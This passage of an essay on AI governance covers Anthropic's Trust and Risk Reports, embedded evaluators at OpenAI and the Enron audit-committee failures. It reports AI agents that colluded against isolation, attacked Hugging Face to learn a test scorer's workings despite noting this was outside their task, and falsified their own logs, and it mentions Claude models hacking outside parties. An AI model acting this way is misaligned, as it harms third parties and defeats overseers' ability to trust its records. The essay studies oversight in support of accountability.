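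Reports of breaches take another route. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Management investigates, updates the board every quarter and promptly tells it about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The policy doesn't list the Trust among the recipients. For people whose main job is to judge directors, this is a serious omission, since the way a board handled a real breach is about the best evidence they could get. There is also a gap at the top. When a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member has to be among those who receive it, but the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. (Anthropic has a separate policy on such reports, which may fill some of these gaps.)

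The framework gives trustees no right to question staff in private or to commission tests of a model. If they request an outside review, it covers only the report. The reviewers see almost all of the report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but it doesn't promise them access to the model or the logs. Anthropic's separate pledge to admit embedded evaluators might provide some of the missing information, if the evaluators' findings reach the trustees.

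The policy doesn't mention pay, staff, advisers or a budget for the Trust. The rule against a financial stake presumably excludes payment in shares, but it doesn't specify who pays any fees the trustees receive or who would pay an expert they wanted to consult. Anthropic conducts the outside reviews that trustees request, so it presumably pays for them. But a trustee who wants a second opinion on a chart before a briefing has no assured source other than the people who made it.

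All the rights in the framework are revocable. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Trust. By contrast, OpenAI's committee has an approval right that rests on an agreement with California. The trustees do have some recourse, because they elect most of the board that would have to approve the change.

### From the drafting team to the trustees

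A Risk Report passes through management's hands several times before a trustee reads it. The table follows the steps in the policy.

| Step | What happens | What management selects or edits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The report covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered | Which internal models qualify |
| Drafting | Internal experts assess the risks and write the report | Which evidence to include beyond the evaluations |
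| Feedback | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses | Which criticisms lead to changes |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | The final text, and what to train or deploy |
| Delivery | They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust | The exact timing, since the policy only requires them to be prompt |
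| Publication | Anthropic publishes a version with redactions | What the public can't read |

The internal feedback may be the most valuable part of the package for the trustees. If an employee objected that a test was too easy, the trustees can read the objection even if the final report plays it down. They are less certain to receive feedback from outsiders. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any that is available, but the list of what they pass on to the trustees mentions only internal feedback. The omission may just be loose drafting, and the trustees could ask for the outside feedback.

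Management would also find it hard to put a plain falsehood in a report, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. Omitting something would be easier, since an employee who reads the report may not know about a test that another team ran.

Management has normally made its decision by the time the package arrives. If an outside review follows, the reviewers get the report within a week of the trustees and have 30 days to comment. An objection could therefore come as late as 37 days after the trustees get the report, when customers may already be using the model. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing such reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

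When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a much riskier model in internal use, it has 30 days to do so after recognising the risk. The briefings could fill these gaps, but under the policy they need only happen "regularly", which could mean weekly or twice a year.

Trustees can still learn something from a review that they couldn't work out for themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes METR's response to a Risk Report as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low. A trustee who read only the conclusion would have no reason to worry, but a poor method might give the wrong answer about the next model.

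The trustees do get a vote in one case. Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other developers already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, they could avoid the vote by basing the report mainly on other grounds.

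### The dispute over undisclosed terms

Critics have long complained that outsiders can't tell how strong the Trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* highlighted statements by Anthropic and its lawyers that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a failsafe. In early October 2026 loops objected that the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

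Anthropic's registration statement, which became public on 26 October, addressed part of the complaint. NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors can't do it alone, and any one founder can block it. This is stronger protection than the earlier talk of a supermajority suggested. But the seven include the chief executive and the president. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so all seven would have a similar reason to object to a costly delay.

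The founders' special voting share eventually lapses. If the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then matter much more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to run Anthropic then but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke's appointment fits that description fairly well. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. He may be excellent at choosing directors but still need help judging whether a capability test was too easy.

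Anthropic declined to comment for the Reuters report that The Standard carried. In its filing, Anthropic defends the plans for a possible loss of the Class T stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report will appear annually and ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to address the public. Readers would need to know what the trustees were able to check to judge how much weight their assessment deserves.

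In 2026, Claude models hacked outside parties during tests. Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. It is also unclear what the trustees knew at the time, or whether they had any part in the letter or in decisions to pause training.

The current policy would guarantee the trustees little in a similar case. A model can escape a badly configured test without anyone breaching the policy, so the rules on reporting breaches might not apply. A briefing would probably cover the incident, but management would be giving its own explanation of the cause, and the trustees have no express right to the logs they would need to check it. The policy also lets Anthropic pause development at its discretion and doesn't generally require the trustees' consent before work resumes.

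## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Committee members who can't check a company's logs themselves could rely on outside specialists to do it. Three such specialists spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

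OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Reading every transcript would have meant about 72 per person per day. Many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and a person would need more than a week to read one of those. So the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents and checked what they could by hand. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

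They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were working on a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible to complete as set. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and they went ahead even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A committee deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests would want to know that the agents had noted this, but could easily miss it in a briefing that described only a faulty test environment.

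The investigators' technical skill mattered most when they had to judge whether their material was complete. OpenAI first invited them for two days. During that visit and the next, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this set had gaps, and for their third visit the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. If the work had ended after two days, they would have seen just over a fifth of the final total. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Few part-time committee members would know how to run such a check or think to ask for one.

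### The limits of six days

The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

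The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified small parts of their own record. The cases the investigators found were easy to spot, but a right to raw records is worth less if the model under investigation can alter them. A committee would want its evaluators to test for this before relying on a log.

The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That sum alone falls within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire audit at their lowest level. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use its model, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. A committee that sent in its own evaluators without a budget for computing would have to ask management for both the credits and the higher limit.

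OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well the company's safeguards worked. They also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. This last omission matters because OpenAI had asked the Safety and Security Committee to oversee the company's investigation, and the outsiders who knew the incident best had no mandate to help the committee judge that investigation.

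OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state at the start of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but the investigators would be risking their reputations if it were false.

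METR wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and Wijk and colleagues write that this wish affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, so this pressure came from their need for access.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to accept them. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

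METR had already done some work with both companies' internal systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a test, published in March, of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. These were separate exercises, each with its own terms. The pledges suggested a more permanent arrangement, in which an evaluator could follow up a doubt without negotiating a new visit.

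OpenAI had also tried a form of embedding before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

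OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A committee relying on the published version would have known little more than the general public. With the full report, it could have listed the weaknesses and asked someone other than the engineers responsible to confirm each repair.

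Anthropic's pledge is harder to assess because little is public about how the company has carried it out. In mid-November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported only that Anthropic had said it would set up the programme. OpenAI's terms are more specific.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

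The table sets out the subject of each assessment and the main things that OpenAI agreed to open.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) | Checkpoints, records of the model's training and test attempts, and monitoring records, all from that run |
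| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The new agreements go well beyond the usual testing of a finished model, because assessors can also examine how OpenAI trained the model and how it monitors the model in use. OpenAI had described its earlier practice as letting outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints before a release. Apollo's team of six has four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A committee would ask similar questions before letting a company use a model internally.

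Four months is still a fixed period, whereas Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October 2026, had argued that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify such claims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much shorter on-site pilot of six weeks, which the two organisations intend to follow with about eight weeks in early 2027.

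OpenAI also keeps considerable control over what the assessors see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. In many cases it also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which may affect its judgement, but these terms come from the assessors' own announcements. Each ground is reasonable in itself, but an evaluator who has not seen a file can't easily tell whether the ground applies. A committee member with security clearance inside the company could look at the file and decide.

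Goodfire's engagement looks the least like an audit. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but a committee would need somebody else to tell it whether OpenAI had acted on Goodfire's findings.

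Mowshowitz's broader objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A committee would probably want to start there. If the company's safety framework requires a test before release, an evaluator can find out whether somebody ran it, when, and on which version of the model.

Assessors and the company will sometimes disagree about access or redactions. OpenAI's announcement has a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but accounts of the terms by NPR, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz don't mention any role for the Safety and Security Committee, including as a recipient of the reports. If the executives who limited access also make the final decision, an evaluator who disagrees can only object publicly. Apollo has secured some right to do so, because its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

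### Who may speak to the evaluators

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's evaluators may have substantive conversations with. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything important. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack.

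An approved list can exclude the people an evaluator most needs to meet. Suppose an engineer thinks a test was too easy and her manager disagrees. If the manager helps choose who is on the list, the engineer may be left off, and approaching the evaluators would reveal to the company that she had something to say. Access to internal chat would partly solve this, because the evaluators could find her objection without exposing her as a source. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps if they already know whom to ask for.

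Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But it leaves OpenAI to confirm or refuse to confirm an embarrassing claim about itself, and a refusal tells readers little if they can't learn what the claim was. The rule should matter much less to a committee, which needs to know what the engineer said but doesn't need to publish it. The terms that Apollo quotes restrict publication, so they may allow a confidential briefing to the committee, and OpenAI could easily clarify whether they do.

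Employees may be cautious even with an evaluator on site. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He says the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The three have since criticised the November pilot, saying its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They see it as a retreat from Altman's promise.

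One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given what Altman had already promised, and wrote that nobody had a good answer. People whom a company has just dismissed are not neutral witnesses, but anybody can check their complaint about the terms by comparing those terms with the promise.

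Outsiders can't easily judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, a researcher on Apollo's approved list now has to wonder which answers might get them fired. The safest course is to say less or repeat only what is in the documents, in which case the interview adds very little. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors. A committee with its own evaluators could go further by getting written permission in advance, so that anything an employee told them in good faith counted as authorised. The evaluators would have their own duty of confidentiality.

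### Security and the meaning of "employee-level"

OpenAI says its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step.

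The companies have reason to worry about security, because evaluators move between competitors. Reuters has reported that AI developers fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Company laptops that stay on the premises and waiting periods before an evaluator works for a competitor are good ways to address that risk. The risk also partly justifies the ban on Slack, since a search of the whole company's messages would turn up business plans and personal matters along with safety discussions. OpenAI could give evaluators access only to the channels where staff discuss training, testing and incidents. Security is a weaker reason for the approved list, because employees who aren't on it know no more secrets than those who are, and evaluators are already bound to keep what they hear confidential.

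The lack of standards is a weaker defence because METR had proposed some. On 28 July, after the Hugging Face attack and one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of what an independent investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the main items: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. The August investigation included staff interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts for the chosen dates, but not access to the main model or a search of the training data.

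In October, METR proposed a broader assessment that would look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents before an incident occurs. According to Mother Jones, the proposal would let assessors use roughly the same code and infrastructure as the developer's own staff who work on such problems. That would include its simulation tools and the code it trains models with. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was less expansive than this proposed broad survey of misalignment. The agreement covers one training run. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a survey of the most prominent run could miss problems elsewhere.

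Even full employee-level access might not be enough for a committee. When Wijk and colleagues asked to query that research model, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was probably prudent, but a committee deciding what to do with it might need somebody to run it again under strict controls, which would require a greater right of access than the staff have.

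### Whose evaluators are they?

In the August investigation and the November pilot, OpenAI negotiated the work with the evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee may benefit if management passes the results on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, evaluators who report to management raise *e*, the chance that management knows the options. A committee needs a higher *E*, its own chance of knowing them. In the earlier example, *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.9 and management's choice suits the committee six times in ten. If evaluators raise *e* to 1, the committee's payoff rises from 0.586 to 0.64. If they raise *E* to 0.5 instead, it rises to 0.77.

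The choice of client first affects which questions an evaluator is asked to answer. Management has good reasons to ask how its agents behaved or whether its monitors have gaps, and OpenAI deserves credit for asking both. Management has less reason to pay for an inquiry into whether its executives ignored a warning. A committee could have asked the August investigators to also examine why staff advised on 27 June that the tests could continue and whether the planned repairs would have prevented the attack.

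OpenAI's comments on the August draft report led the investigators to correct errors and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such comments often improve a report, but emphasis matters a lot to busy readers, and a committee that receives only the final version can't see what was on the first page of the draft. If the committee engaged the evaluators itself, it could read the draft at the same time as management and see management's objections next to the original text.

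The prospect of further work may influence evaluators more than either of these. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI are discussing a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have yet to agree on its scope. Each evaluator will write its first report while OpenAI can still decline the next project. METR says it accepts no payment for such work, so a committee couldn't remove this pressure by paying for it and would have to control whether evaluators are invited back. US law deals with a similar problem in accounting by making a listed company's audit committee responsible for appointing the outside auditor.

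A committee's evaluators might get less cooperation than the August investigators got at OpenAI. The company's researchers made time for those investigators during an unusually busy period and answered their questions openly, and the company twice extended the work when it could have ended it. Staff might be more guarded with people a committee had sent to check on them, much as the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model tells a strict board less. The power to delay releases would help a committee get cooperation, as it does with requests for data.

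The committee would also need a member or employee to manage the evaluators. An outsider can work out that a set of transcripts is incomplete, but the manager has to decide what the outsider should examine, notice when the agreed questions leave out the repairs, and compare the findings with what the company's management said a month earlier. One experienced person could probably do this for several engagements a year. The company's management would still issue the passes, laptops and accounts, so the committee's right to hire evaluators would need to come with a duty on the company to give them access.

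## Audit committees before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Much like an AI safety committee, a listed company's audit committee has to judge technical work from management's description of it. Its members are outside directors, usually with other jobs. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company whose audit committee had very strong credentials. The Act lets audit committees choose the company's outside auditor, hire their own experts and decide how much the company must pay for both.

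### Enron's directors and what they knew

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. The chairman of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor, and another of the six members was a chartered accountant. Only one member seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). But the committee usually met for only an hour or two around each of the board's five regular meetings a year, and directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers.

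In 1999 the board allowed Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run private investment funds, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron, so he had an interest on both sides of every deal. Some of the deals were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but the protection rested mainly on Enron's own shares. It would fail if the shares and the investments fell together, as they did in late 2000 and early 2001. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded in *Report of Investigation* that such deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

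The board knew about Fastow's conflict of interest and adopted controls that required two senior officers to approve every deal with the funds and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. For its first review, in February 2000, the committee received one sheet of paper listing eight deals, with a name, an approximate dollar value and at most ten words on each. The members spent 15 to 30 minutes on the list, or about two to four minutes per deal. A year later they gave the same amount of time to twelve deals.

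The report by Powers and colleagues came from an inquiry that Enron's own board set up in October 2001. It found that the board's committees had been missing important information in at least five respects. The table sets these beside what the directors could have asked for, drawing partly on the Senate's report. (The Raptors were the vehicles Enron used for the later protection deals, and Arthur Andersen was its outside auditor.)

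| What the committees saw | What others knew | What directors could have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| A list of eight deals for 1999 | There had been ten | The approval sheets, usually a few pages each |
| A projected return of about 18 per cent for LJM2 | Nearly six months later, Fastow showed the fund's investors a figure of 51 per cent (69 in the Senate's account) | The fund's report to its investors |
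| A presentation on the Raptors in February 2001 | Two of them owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay | Figures on whether each vehicle could pay |
| Apparently nothing about a rescue of the Raptors in March 2001 | The shortfall had reached about $500 million, and Enron put in about $800 million of contracts for its own shares | Very little, since they didn't know of the shortfall |
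| Andersen's report of "no material weaknesses" | Andersen's partners had discussed serious concerns a week earlier | They apparently did ask, in a private session |

The last row is the most discouraging for anyone designing a committee. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest. They reportedly decided to suggest that a special committee of Enron's board review whether the deals were fair. A week later, two people from that meeting met the audit committee, apparently without managers present. The committee asked them a sensible question in the right setting, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that they raised any concern about the funds. They had a reason to keep quiet, because Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the deals with Fastow's funds and a related partnership,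 on top of its audit fees.

The Senate subcommittee put much more weight on what the directors had heard. It described an audit committee meeting in London on 7 February 1999 at which Andersen handed out a single page that rated Enron's accounting on four issues and gave each at least one rating of "high" risk. In notes that the committee did not receive, the lead auditor wrote that many of the practices "push limits". A lawyer for one of the lead auditor's colleagues later told the subcommittee that the auditors had discussed this point with the committee. Andersen didn't recommend any change, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

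Jaedicke testified that he knew the transactions were risky and innovative but did not recall hearing that they pushed limits. He said that when the committee asked Andersen about them in private, Andersen usually replied that it was comfortable with them. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, called a director's role a "part-time job" and said that nobody could blame directors for problems others had concealed from them.

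The subcommittee replied that many of the problems had not been concealed. No member of the audit committee ever requested an approval sheet for a deal with Fastow's funds. One director received LJM2's offering document in the post and threw it away unread. The document named two of Fastow's subordinates as principals in the fund, and neither had obtained the waiver that Enron's code of conduct required.

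The two reports agree more than their emphasis suggests, since Powers and colleagues also fault the directors for "failing to demand more information". The two investigations also had different evidence. Powers and colleagues' internal inquiry could not compel anyone to cooperate, and Andersen did not let its staff give interviews. The Senate issued more than 50 subpoenas, and its investigators had the auditor's handwritten notes.

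Both reports had critics with something at stake. An Andersen spokesman said that Enron's board had "handpicked" the three people who wrote the internal report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Winokur was indeed one of the three, although only two of them, presumably the others, took part in judging the board. A lawyer for the directors called the Senate's report "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

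The Senate's reading of the annual reviews seems right. The approval sheets were short, and anyone who asked for them would have discovered that some lacked signatures and that some deals had no sheet. Powers and colleagues have the better case on the March 2001 rescue, because directors can't ask for the papers of a transaction they have never heard of. A stronger information right would have helped with the annual reviews only if someone had found the time to use it.

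### How section 301 takes control away from management

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to bar stock exchanges from listing companies whose audit committees lack certain powers. The SEC did this in 2003 with Rule 10A-3, which it explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a company gets an opportunity to correct a breach before it loses its listing. According to a note to the rule, the rule's main requirements concern "the assignment of responsibility as between the audit committee and management".

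An episode at Enron helps show what the assignment changes. The company's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, says he took serious concerns about Fastow's funds to its president, Jeffrey Skilling, in March 2000. Skilling disputes important parts of this account. Powers and colleagues write that, if McMahon is right, Skilling apparently took no action. McMahon didn't go to the board.

Under Rule 10A-3, the audit committee must set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. A worried treasurer can then take a concern to the committee even if the president ignores it. However, the rule doesn't specify who first reads the complaints. If the committee lets the company's lawyers sort them, management regains some control over which complaints reach the committee.

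If the committee receives the complaint but can't tell whether the deals are sound, it may engage independent lawyers and other advisers "as it determines necessary", so management can't block the advice by calling it unnecessary. Enron's committee could have asked an accountant who earned nothing from the company to read the papers on the Raptors. Charles Elson, a governance expert, told the Senate that Andersen's risk ratings might have justified bringing in a third party.

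A finance chief who could refuse to pay the committee's adviser could in effect block the advice, so the rule requires the company to provide appropriate funding "as determined by the audit committee". Management still makes the payment, but the committee sets the amount. The funding clause in the U.S. Code covers the auditor and the committee's advisers, and the SEC's rule adds the committee's ordinary administrative expenses. That addition would presumably cover a secretary, but it is less clear that it would cover permanent analysts, whom an AI safety committee would need more.

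The committee is also directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The auditor must report directly to the committee. An auditor who tells the committee something awkward should therefore have less reason to fear losing next year's contract. OpenAI's embedded evaluators lack this protection because they negotiate their next project with the company.

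The rule also bars committee members from being affiliated with the company or taking consulting or advisory fees from it, which would have ruled out some of the financial ties the Senate found between Enron and its directors. But the rule does not cap directors' fees. Enron valued a director's pay for 2000 at about $350,000, more than twice the average at large US companies, and a director may be reluctant to risk that income by challenging management.

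Rule 10A-3 gives the audit committee no express right to see records or question employees. Audit committees can manage without one because their members are directors, who have inspection rights, and because an auditor who can't see the books can refuse to approve the accounts. Listed companies have to file audited accounts, so a refusal causes them immediate trouble. An AI evaluator who can't see a log can usually only object in a report, and the company can release the model anyway. Rules for a safety committee modeled on 10A-3 would have to add a right of access or make the evaluator's approval a condition of release.

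Section 301 might not have saved Enron. The audit committee already met Andersen in private, and Powers and colleagues thought the annual reviews had given it a chance to seek outside advice. A lack of suspicion seems to have held its members back more than a lack of permission. The clause on appointing and paying the auditor is the most likely to have made a difference, since Andersen might have been franker in February 2001 if the committee had controlled its fees.

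The rule would apply to Anthropic once its shares are listed on a US exchange. An audit committee member who doubted a revenue figure could then hire an accountant at the company's expense, but the company's safety framework would not give trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust a similar right to hire an expert if they doubted a capability test.

### What auditors and committee members have reported

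Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed auditors before and after the Act about their clients. For *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002), they spoke to 36 auditors, many of whom thought audit committees were too weak to settle a serious dispute with management. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), they spoke to 30 audit managers and partners, who described committees as considerably more active, knowledgeable and powerful.

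But the auditors in the later study also said that management still strongly influenced which auditors a company appointed or dismissed, a decision section 301 had given to the committee. They said committees often stayed passive when the auditor and management disagreed.

This looks like the gap between formal and real authority that Aghion and Tirole describe. The finance staff work with the auditors for months and know who is thorough, slow or expensive, while the committee sees the auditors only at meetings. When the contract comes up for renewal, the committee would naturally ask the chief financial officer for a recommendation. An AI safety committee with the right to choose evaluators could easily ask the head of research in the same way.

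*The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal, 2009) draws on interviews with 42 audit committee members. Many tried hard to monitor the company's reporting and avoided joining committees that existed for show. But the interviews also contained evidence of ceremonial procedures, which make a committee look diligent without checking very much.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of section 301. The two groups of auditors were separate samples, and the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls. Committee members have a reason to describe themselves as diligent. The reports of management's continuing influence are perhaps the most credible findings, since auditors gain nothing by admitting that they still depend on the people they audit.

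The improvement is most credible where the committee now has its own source of information. Auditors, anonymous employees and hired experts can tell it things that management would have left out. The committee still depends on management to learn what the company is planning, why it chose a particular estimate and, usually, what happened when something went wrong. At Enron, committee chairmen worked out their agendas by telephone with management before each meeting. Section 301 has no rule about agendas, so a company can comply fully while its management largely decides what the audit committee discusses.

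### Warnings that never reached the board

Enron's directors received warnings and did little with them, but the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice-cream maker, apparently received none. In 2015 contamination with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, led to widespread recalls of the company's products. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* reports that the contamination was linked to three deaths. The company's facilities had allegedly tested positive for listeria from 2013 onwards, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019). Managers received the test reports, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

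A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his claim in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2018). According to JD Supra, the court thought he was questioning how well the board's reporting system worked, not whether the board had one. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It observed that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it.

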